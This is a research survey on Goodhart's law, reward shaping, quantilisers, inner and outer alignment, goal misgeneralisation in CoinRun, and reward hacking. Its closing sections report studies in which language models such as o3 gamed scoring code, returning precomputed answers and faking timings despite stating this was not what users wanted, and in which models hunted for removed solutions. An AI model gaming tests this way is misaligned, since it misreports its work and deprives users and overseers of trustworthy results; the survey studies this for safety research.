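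For an ordinary learning agent, which looks for the best policy in a single environment, the guarantee also requires that the potential is bounded and never falls. Its total rise is then limited, so for any small amount, there is a time after which the potential rises by no more than that amount. From then on, the bonus can hardly favour one policy over another.

A standard test called Mountain Car shows the difference this makes. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on one slope, but its engine is too weak, so it must first roll up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Every step costs 1 point until the car reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues tried three additions to this reward:

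- A reward for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley helped early in training. But the agent eventually learned to stay away from the flag, so that it could go on collecting the reward.
- The same distance used as a potential did not mislead the agent, but it did not help either, possibly because the car has to roll back down and loses points when it does.
- A potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far made the agent learn to reach the flag sooner.

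These guarantees concern the best policy, which a limited agent may never learn. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested three methods of adding a novelty bonus without changing the best policy. They used the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that agents need a novelty bonus to score consistently. None of the three methods did better than the plain bonus, which has no such guarantee. At the last step of the game, one of the three subtracts all the bonuses the agent has earned.

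Forbes and colleagues propose a method that adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best. It outperformed the plain bonus and the three earlier methods. However, the method uses the agent's own estimates to determine which action is best by the game's own score, and those estimates may be poor.

### What it costs to find a good reward

Singh and colleagues had to simulate many lives for each of their 54,000 reward functions. The designer might have done better to use that computation for planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes "weak mitigation", where a helpful reward exists, from "strong mitigation", where the reward is still worth having after counting the computation used to find it.

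They built agents with two parts, one that plans actions to maximise the current internal reward and one that adjusts that reward as the agent goes along, to raise the designer's score. In a small world like the bird's, this design was better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the designer's own reward was better, and at a depth of 11 steps this was optimal.

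The search for a reward was also worth the time it took in Othello. At one of the largest settings, it nearly doubled the time the agent needed for each decision, but the agent still did better than an ordinary agent given the same time. In larger versions of the bird's world, where the agents had to learn their own models, the two-part agents did best at every time limit Bratman and colleagues tried. Some of these worlds had dark rooms, which made the agents' models wrong as well as incomplete.

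A reward function can also encode the decisions that the agent would otherwise have to work out. Let $\pi$ be any policy, and let the reward be 0 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and −1 for anything else. An agent that looks only one step ahead will then follow $\pi$ exactly. Sorg uses this example to argue that choosing a reward is as general as choosing a program, since for any behaviour the designer wants, some reward will produce it. But someone still has to find $\pi$, and the machine has to store it and look up its instructions. The reward also doesn't show what the behaviour is for. Mindermann and Armstrong attribute the same reward to people who want to do exactly what they do.

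### When the agent improves

An internal reward can become a bad one when the agent's limits change. Sorg shows this with an agent that can eat worms or fish. Worms are easy to find and worth 0.04 each. A fish is worth 1, but to catch one the agent has to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn.

Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of up to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish, but not enough time afterwards to make the learning worthwhile. The best reward in this range strongly favours worms and punishes the agent for eating fish, which reverses the designer's preferences. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward instead punishes the agent for eating worms, so that it will not eat its bait. With the designer's own preferences as the reward, the agent switches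 to eating fish only when its lifetime reaches about 40,000 steps.

Each of these rewards is the best one found for a particular agent lifetime. But if a designer chose the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and then let the agent run for 50,000, the agent would keep eating worms and avoiding fish. The designer's own reward is less effective at 25,000 steps but does not have this fault.

The bird with no memory would have a similar problem if someone gave it a memory. Its internal reward is 0.147 for eating a worm, but about 0.89 for doing something it has not done for ten steps. This works because the bird's model is so bad that only a large reward for novelty will get it out of a corridor. A bird that could remember and plan properly would no longer need that reward, but it would still value novelty about six times as much as a worm, and it would be better at finding ways to get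 it. Lidayan and colleagues give the same warning about shaping in general, that more powerful algorithms may get better at maximising the added rewards while earning less of the real ones.

A designer can reduce this risk by making the added reward shrink as the agent improves. The penalty for bad predictions in the dark-room experiment falls towards zero on its own as the model becomes accurate. One method that Forbes and colleagues tested reduces the bonus to zero on a fixed schedule, though the designer has to guess how long the agent will need it. Bratman and colleagues' two-part agents keep adjusting their reward while they run, so the reward can change along with the agent.

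Evolution adjusts its rewards much more slowly. Sorg cites an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about why people still fear a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and someone who relies on a mistaken judgement may not survive to correct it. A fear of all snakes protects people from their errors, but it does not go away when they have better information.

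## What happens when approximate beliefs about value are optimised hard

The proof that an ideal agent chooses the right action assumes that its beliefs are correct, but a bounded agent's beliefs can at best be nearly correct. If its estimates are slightly wrong about every action, it loses only a little. But an agent that searches hard for the action with the highest estimate tends to find the actions it overestimates most. One large overestimate of an unusual action can therefore do more harm than many small errors.

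### One wrong number

In the earlier example, an agent chose between option A, with a high but unreliable score of 3, and option B, with a lower but more reliable score. It chose wrongly because it took the variance of A's error to be 0.25 when it was 4. An estimate of 0.5 is closer to the truth but leads to the same mistake. The agent then values A at 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2.0 and picks it over B, which it correctly values at 1.2. A is actually worth only 0.6 on average.

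The agent didn't need to know the exact variance. Any guess above 1.5 would have led it to choose B, so guesses of 2 or 20 would both have been harmless.

The same mistake does more damage when the agent has more options. With 1,000 options of each kind, the highest-scoring unreliable option is actually worth about 1.4 on average, and the highest-scoring reliable one about 2.9. The agent nearly always takes the unreliable one because it expects about 4.8 from it. With a million options of each kind, it gets about 2.2 when it could have had 4.3. Searching more options still helps the agent, but it continues to get only about half of what the best-scoring reliable option would give.

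### When small errors stay small

Suppose the agent's estimate $\hat V(a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $V(a)$ for every action. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest estimate and $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$V(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V(a^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however many actions it searches. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use this fact to work out what small errors do to an agent that acts for ever. The agent gets between 0 and 1 point at each step, with a discount rate $\gamma$, so the most it can get in total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If its objective is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, it loses at most

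$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If its objective is right but its probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent can get at most 100 points. The error in the objective loses it at most 2 points, but the bound on the loss from the error in its predictions is 99.5 points.

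The second bound may be up to twice the real worst-case loss, but that loss is still about half of all the value available. Suppose a robot vacuum can clean the landing at the top of the stairs for 1 point a step, or the bedroom for 0.99. On the landing it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling and breaking permanently, but it believes the chance is almost zero. It chooses the landing and gets about 50 points on average, instead of the 99 it would have got in the bedroom. The loss is large because a small error about a lasting change affects everything that comes afterwards, while a small error about value adds only a small loss at each step.

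Even when Tětek and colleagues make errors of the same size at random, rather than in the worst possible places, the agent still loses an average of 0.5 points in some environments from errors in its objective, or about 11 from errors in its predictions.

They also consider agents that can rewrite their own programs. Everitt and other researchers had proved in 2016 that perfectly rational agents do not make themselves worse in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that this remains true of an agent with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong objective, provided that it optimises perfectly. But an agent that sometimes accepts a plan $\varepsilon$ worse than the best can deteriorate until, by step $t$, it is losing as much as

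$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

At a discount rate of 0.99, losing all 100 points from step 460 onwards counts for less than 1 point at the start. An agent that is careless about a single point could therefore adopt a change that makes it useless from then on. This is no loss to a designer who cares that little about the future, but many designers discount only to make the calculations manageable. The result is a worst case and assumes that nobody corrects the agent.

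### Does averaging over objectives help?

An agent that is unsure of its objective can average over many candidates. In Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), the claim is that an agent that properly accounts for all its uncertainty in this way has no Goodhart problem left. Demski disputes this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*

Demski starts from the intuition that if optimising a nearly right objective is unsafe, then optimising a weighted average of such objectives should be unsafe too, because the average is also only nearly right. The average may be closer to the truth and so remain safe under more optimisation, but Demski sees no reason why it should remain safe under unlimited optimisation.

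The next argument concerns calibration. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by a systematic correction, such as lowering all the high ones. Bayes' rule guarantees calibration if the agent's beliefs are correct, but not in general. Even methods designed to achieve calibration need experience to do so, and an agent has little experience of extreme values. Demski had earlier written that Bayes' rule defeats the simplest form of Goodhart's law, but withdraws that claim in this post.

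The agent may choose the worst outcome by the true objective even when that objective is among the candidates. For example, if every objective is scaled so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and the true one has a weight of 0.4, then a plan worth 0 by the true objective and 1 by all the others has an expected value of 0.6. The agent prefers this plan to one that is worth 0.59 by every objective, including the true one. The weights set the rate at which the agent trades one objective for another, but don't guarantee each objective a share of the results.

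A weight $w$ above one half does give some protection. The plan that is best by the true objective has an expected value of at least $w$, so the agent will not choose a plan with less. If the chosen plan is worth $v$ by the true objective, then $wv + (1-w) \ge w$, and therefore

$$v \;\ge\; 2 - \frac{1}{w}.$$

At a weight of 0.6, the agent is guaranteed to achieve at least a third of the best possible value, but this guarantee no longer holds at a weight of one half or below.

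One comment on the post gives the example of an AI that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It might look for an object that works as both. But if that object needs more than twice as much metal as a paperclip or a staple, the AI does better by making only paperclips or only staples.

### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong replied that the argument about weights holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when something they care about runs short, the agent will not take the last of it. Suppose an agent divides its resources between two objectives, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and each objective values its share $x$ in the same way. The best division then depends on how quickly the returns diminish:

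| Value of a share $x$ | Share for the objective with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|
| $x$ | 0% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 1.2% |
| $\log x$ | 10% |
| $-1/x$ | 25% |

In the last two rows, having none of something is infinitely bad, which is an extreme version of the idea that value is fragile. Armstrong is therefore right that a weight below one half need not be fatal, but the agent has to know which row describes the true objective. If the true objective behaves like $\log x$ and the agent treats everything as linear, the objective with a weight of 0.1 still gets nothing.

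Armstrong develops the reply in *When Goodharting is optimal*, which also argues that sacrificing a candidate objective can be reasonable. Suppose a robot can serve only one of two objectives at a time, and each is equally likely to turn out more probable than the other. If the robot's policy is chosen before anyone knows which one that is, the best policy by both objectives is to follow whichever turns out more probable, rather than run back and forth between them. Armstrong suggests that people fear the result because they know things about their values that they have left out of the model.

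The post gives conditions under which there is no need to worry unduly. The agent must average over the candidate objectives instead of picking the likeliest, and put them on comparable scales so that it does not favour those that are easy to score highly on. It must also allow for diminishing returns. The ideal objective must be among the candidates, and its prior probability must not be unfairly low. Armstrong considers this last condition the hardest to meet, because a preference for simple hypotheses lowers the prior of a complicated objective, and human values are probably complicated.

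A reader adds that the shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that candidates whose returns diminish slowly would probably dominate the average. The suggested remedy is to rescale those candidates, but then someone has to choose the scale.

Demski agrees that this kind of information reduces the problem but isn't sure that it removes it. Demski also expects overlap between the plausible candidates to help somewhat. They all fit the same evidence about people, so a plan that is terrible by one of them will often be bad by others. Nobody in the exchange measures how much overlap there is. Armstrong's defence of the average works only when the agent already knows a good deal about the shape of human values, so Demski's doubt about approximate beliefs mostly remains.

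### Beliefs about one's own errors

An agent that suspects its beliefs are wrong can include the suspicion in its calculations. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B is unsure whether the variance of A's error is 0.5 or 4, and gives each a probability of one half. A score as high as 3 is about four and a half times as probable if the variance is 4, so on seeing it the agent becomes 82 per cent sure of the larger figure. It then values A at

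$$0.18 \times 2.0 + 0.82 \times 0.6 \approx 0.86,$$

and correctly chooses B.

This is an improvement, but it depends on the new probabilities. If the agent starts out more than about 77 per cent sure that the variance is 0.5, it still chooses A. To guard against that mistake, it would need beliefs about how far to trust its own confidence, and those could also be wrong.

The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent replaces a crude proxy with its estimate of true value given the proxy, but that estimate is also a proxy for the one an ideal agent would make. Each further layer of beliefs has the same problem. The team suspects that layers beyond the first do not help, since an agent that could improve its estimate by thinking about its own errors should have used that knowledge from the start. This is plainly right for an ideal agent. A bounded agent may well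 have overlooked something the first time, as the example shows, but at some point it has to stop adding layers and act.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have distinguished four kinds of Goodhart failure, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

- Regressional failures occur because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Option A's high score is another.
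- Extremal failures occur when optimisation leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship breaks down. Stronger suction makes a robot vacuum clean better, until it is strong enough to tear up the carpet.
- Causal failures occur when the proxy goes along with the goal but does not bring it about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. Someone who selects answers for their length may get longer answers that are no better.
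- Adversarial failures occur when someone manipulates the proxy. That could be a person who wants a better score, or the AI system that the proxy is supposed to guide.

Correct beliefs would prevent all four failures, because the agent would already have allowed for extreme cases, causal structure and attempts to game the proxy. With approximate beliefs, extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the difference between estimating values within the range of the data and beyond it. A proxy can pass every test on ordinary cases and then fail suddenly as the agent becomes more capable.

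### Things the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that leave out some of the things people care about, rather than giving them the wrong weight. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

If such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that its objective includes.

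Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, so that the four add up to 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, and designers who checked only these early results would see an improvement. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1.

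Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more alarming result for cases where every sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete proxy in such cases eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second "if" matters a great deal. Suppose people care about the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, and that $2^x + 2^y$ can be at most 20. An agent that maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 of each, but slightly better off if they started with 2 of each. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. Neth adds that the theorem does not cover objectives with a limit on how bad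 things can get, although proxies can fail under those too.

Neth's simpler condition is that some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its minimum now, and that any world where it is at its minimum would be worse than the present one. An agent that finishes optimising such a proxy must then leave things worse than it found them. This account is more convincing because the condition applies to familiar cases. A university department that rewards only the number of papers may gain at first, but it would be worse off than before if the papers lost all their significance. Like the original theorem, the result applies only once optimisation is finished and does not show how soon the harm begins.

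Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the agent does no harm if it keeps every attribute the proxy omits constant. They also show that people can reach the best possible state by combining this restriction with regular updates to the proxy, so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, when they used a proxy to avoid doing so. A less demanding plan is to stop the agent whenever things start getting worse, though the harm may take time to appear or have another cause.

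Averaging over candidate objectives doesn't help if they all leave out the same important attribute. Armstrong accepts this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, and adds that putting a variable in the wrong category can be as bad. An agent that classes something essential as merely desirable may trade all of it away.

### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy that includes everything that matters can still fail if some of its errors are enormous. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error. How much true value we can infer from a very high score then depends on the tails of the value and error distributions, meaning how quickly large values and large errors become rare.

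Normal distributions have light tails. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, of the samples at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred are at least five above it. Because extreme values and extreme errors are both so rare, a very high score usually comes from a fairly high value combined with a fairly large error. If value and error have the same variance, an option's expected value is half its score, so it always rises with the score.

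When errors have heavy tails, enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and an extreme score is most likely due to one of them. Suppose true values are normally distributed with variance 1, and the probability density of a large error of size $x$ is proportional to $1/x^3$. An option with a high score $u$ is then worth about $3/u$ on average, or 0.3 for a score of 10 and 0.03 for a score of 100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a strong Goodhart's law, because among the highest scores, higher scores go with lower true values on average.

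An agent that knew the shape of the error distribution's tail would choose an option with a moderate score. An agent that assumed normal errors with a variance of 1 would expect a value of 50 from the option with a score of 100. It might never discover its mistake through ordinary experience, since normal errors and the actual errors differ most in cases that it hardly ever sees.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for an agent that accepts any option whose estimated value is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have light enough tails, raising the threshold raises the average true value without limit, as long as true value has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value does, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random.

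They also examine a safeguard that companies usually apply when training language models on human feedback, which is to penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. With heavy tails, a model can raise its average score while incurring almost no penalty. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one output in a million scores above 1,000. If the model produces these outputs one time in a hundred instead, its average score rises by about 20, and the divergence is about 0.08. It can get the same rise by producing outputs that score above a million once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. As the threshold rises, the penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain stays the same, and the gain may consist entirely of errors.

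Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is reassuring only if the errors are also independent of true value. Gao and colleagues had found that optimising such scores for too long makes the answers worse, which should not happen with independent, light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on true value.

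Kwa and colleagues give an example of how this could matter. True values are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other options are scored exactly. The scores are right on average for every true value, and no distribution has a heavy tail. But nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options with large errors, so the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold stays low, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues say this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but it tends to 1.

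A designer can remove the heavy tails by confining the scores to a fixed range. But real value can have heavy tails too. With its scores confined this way, an agent that trades shares for profit would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one, or an enormous gain to a large one.

### Choosing from the top few per cent

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, an agent might do better not to aim for them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer first chooses a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. The agent ranks these actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, which the designer sets at, for example, 10 per cent.

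A quantiliser takes any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected harm, including harm that its objective leaves out, is therefore at most $1/q$ times as high. Suppose one in a million of the things a person might do is a disaster that gets the highest score. A maximiser that finds it will choose it every time, while a quantiliser set to the top 1 per cent will choose it at most once in 10,000 times. Taylor proved that no other strategy gets a higher score with the same guarantee.

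The agent gives up some performance for this. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limits on the amount of optimisation are unlikely to be worth the loss in performance, because they restrict an agent's good plans along with its bad ones.

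The guarantee is also much weaker for repeated decisions. If an agent picks from the top 1 per cent ten times in a row, it may be $100^{10}$ times as likely as a person to carry out a particular sequence of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about how the hidden costs at different steps are related.

*When to use quantilization* argues that the method suits tasks where the hidden effects of an action can be far worse than the objective shows, but not much better. If the hidden harm is limited, the agent may do better to maximise. If hidden effects can be enormous in both directions, even a quantiliser has no guarantee, because it may leave out the rare actions whose hidden benefits made up for the harm done by others. In that case only exact imitation is safe, and the agent is no safer than the person it imitates.

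Demski likes that a designer who is surer of the objective can safely choose a smaller $q$. This fits the idea that approximate beliefs justify only limited optimisation, though the designer still has to decide how sure to be.

### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious agent could choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this means switching the robot off immediately. Without further assumptions, a robot might destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in its score, so no proxy is safe to optimise, even briefly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a more useful answer only by assuming that the robot does not waste resources.

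Armstrong compares maximising an average over candidate objectives with maximising their minimum. If one objective is already doing very badly, an agent that maximises the minimum would sacrifice nearly everything that matters under the others for a minute chance of improving it. Armstrong argues that any good reason for such caution is also information about what people value, so the designer can include it in the average and let the agent weigh it against other things. This argument is persuasive when the designer can state the reason precisely. Armstrong concedes that people may be bad at allowing for their own biases, in which case maximising the minimum, though cruder, could be safer in practice.

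A comment on Armstrong's post describes a case where worst-case reasoning is better justified. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has laid mines. Suppose there are two roads and one mine. If the driver always takes the road that seems safer, an opponent who can predict this will mine that road every time. A driver who tosses a coin hits the mine only half the time, and no other way of choosing guarantees better. Tossing a coin could not help in the proof about ideal agents, because the proof assumed that an action's true value does not depend on how the agent chooses. That assumption fails here because the opponent places the mine according to how the driver chooses.

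## What finite training does to the objective

Maximisers, quantilisers and worst-case planners all calculate with an objective that someone gave them, or with beliefs about one. A trained neural network may contain neither. Its designers write a training objective, and a program uses it to adjust the network on a finite set of examples. Many goals would fit those examples equally well, so a correct training objective does not guarantee that the network will pursue it. Tests of recent language models have also found cases where a model correctly states what its user wants but works towards something else.

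### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. The training objective, or loss, scores the network's mistakes on each of $n$ examples, and training tries to lower the average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect this average. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it,

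$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times.

In reinforcement learning there are no model answers to compare with. The network tries an action $a$ in situation $s$ and collects a total reward $R$. One of the simplest methods then makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

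where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to that action and $b$ is the reward it usually gets. An action that turned out better than usual becomes more probable, and one that turned out worse becomes less probable.

Both rules use the reward only to determine which way the parameters move. They don't copy the objective into the network, so once training is over, the designers can delete the program that calculates the reward and the network will behave exactly as before. A network may come to represent a goal and plan towards it, but only if doing so improved its score during training.

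Suppose a robot vacuum trains only in homes where all the dirt lies under tables. The goals "clean up dirt" and "clean under tables" then lead to the same rewards, and therefore the same changes to the network, in every training home. More training in similar homes will not favour either goal. The number of goals that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of situations that training leaves out. If there are 20 kinds of situation and training covers 12, there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort the other eight into good and bad, and all of them fit the data.

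An ideal agent would keep all 256 possibilities, weighted by its prior. Training instead produces one set of parameters, which may hold no record of the alternatives. The trained agent's goal depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a type of network and a training method to arrive at some solutions before others.

### Outer and inner alignment

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes the loss function that people use to train a model from the internal objective the model learns. Matching the loss function to what people want is the outer alignment problem. Matching the learned objective to the loss function is the inner alignment problem. If a designer solves only the outer problem, the loss function is correct, but the model may still learn a different objective.

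Hubinger gives more exact definitions in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the objective it appears to have would involve nothing people would judge bad or dangerous. Maximising paperclips is not outer aligned, because it would still be the wrong objective with infinite data.

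This definition idealises training much as the ideal agent idealises decisions, by removing the limits so that any remaining failure must come from the objective. Hubinger uses "perfect training and infinite data" to mean that the model has the lowest possible loss on every input it ever encounters, including those it meets in use. No finite training run can ensure that. A designer with an outer-aligned objective therefore knows that a perfectly trained model would be safe, but doesn't know whether the actual model is safe.

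The optimisation may stop before it reaches the best parameters, or the data may leave out situations that matter. Even if the data includes a situation, the model may not learn to handle it well. If the situation makes up one in a million training examples, handling it badly adds almost nothing to the average loss, though it may be common once people use the model.

One commenter on the post objects that a model only meets a finite number of inputs, so it could get a perfect score by memorising the right answer to each. Intuitively, such a model is not intent aligned. If so, no objective can satisfy the definition, because every objective has an optimal model that merely memorises. Hubinger replies that the definition requires only that the model give the best answer to every input it actually receives. A model that met this standard would behave well even if it had memorised its answers,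 but we would then learn little from theoutcome about what it would pursue on other inputs.

Another commenter imagines a robot whose objective is to beat someone at chess. A weak robot concentrates on its moves, while a stronger one works out how to drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger revised the definition of intent alignment to refer to the best possible policy, so applying the definition means judging the objective by what the strongest robot would do.

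The researcher Alex Turner rejects the strategy behind this division, which is to capture what people want in a loss function, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports his argument that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Work on internal rewards supports part of this argument, since the reward that produces the best behaviour often does not describe the designer's goal. But designers who give up on matching the reward to the goal still need another way to find out what the trained network will pursue.

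### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the tests, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

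The agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

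Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of their agent had learned different things from the same reward for coins. The policy chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just in front of the wall.

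They expect agents to learn a proxy when it correlates with the intended goal in training and either is easier to learn or provides more frequent feedback. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These remedies are simple, but the designers could apply them only because they already knew which two goals the agent had confused.

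If an ideal agent were unsure whether the coin or the wall had earned its reward, it could touch the wall and then go back for the coin, if the level allowed. *CoinRun* describes an agent that comes closer to this. It kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

### Models that know what the user wants

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which had no way of knowing what its designers intended, modern language models often do know. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on programming and research tasks. METR uses "reward hacking" for cases where a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

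In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that the work appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fit what the user intended, and it answered no each time.

An assistant that maximised its user's objective would have dropped the plan as soon as it reached that answer. All the necessary information about the objective was available, so more evidence about the user would not have helped. AIXI has a similar gap between what it can predict about its designers and what it pursues, but its designers chose its goal explicitly, whereas nobody wrote a goal of exploiting tests into o3.

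A model that answers a question correctly may not have acted on the same belief when it chose its plan. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted. However, METR also examined a sample of o3's hidden reasoning with OpenAI's help, and the passages it checked contained much the same plans as o3's visible output. Ignorance of the user's wishes is therefore a poor explanation of the graphics-chip case.

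To test whether o3 treated the tasks as games in which any trick was allowed, METR changed the instructions for another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to exploit the test in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived, so o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, but METR knows of only one case in which a person cheated in the same way.

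The model gains nothing from a high score in METR's tests, because they are not part of its training. METR therefore interprets the behaviour as a habit that earned reward during training and carried over. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides further evidence for this interpretation from a test in which there was no answer to find. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source software projects, with three runs per task, after removing the solutions and cutting off the network.

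On hard tasks, every model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. One model worked out that it was probably in a benchmark and used this to guess where the answer might be. Another remembered that a published solution existed, failed to obtain it, and then solved the problem by analysing the code. The only behaviour Gui's method flagged in Claude Opus 4.8 was inspecting the installed software in a task about a faulty build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

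Gui infers from models' behaviour that they learn this shortcut in training environments that leak the answers. *Countdown-Code* (2026) instead followed models through training and found that reward hacking carried over to other programming tasks. The rates were lower on the harder set of tasks, possibly because hard tasks are more difficult to exploit.

### How often it happens, and what reduces it

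METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. On RE-Bench, another set, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 per cent of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the RE-Bench tasks, though those tasks may also be harder.

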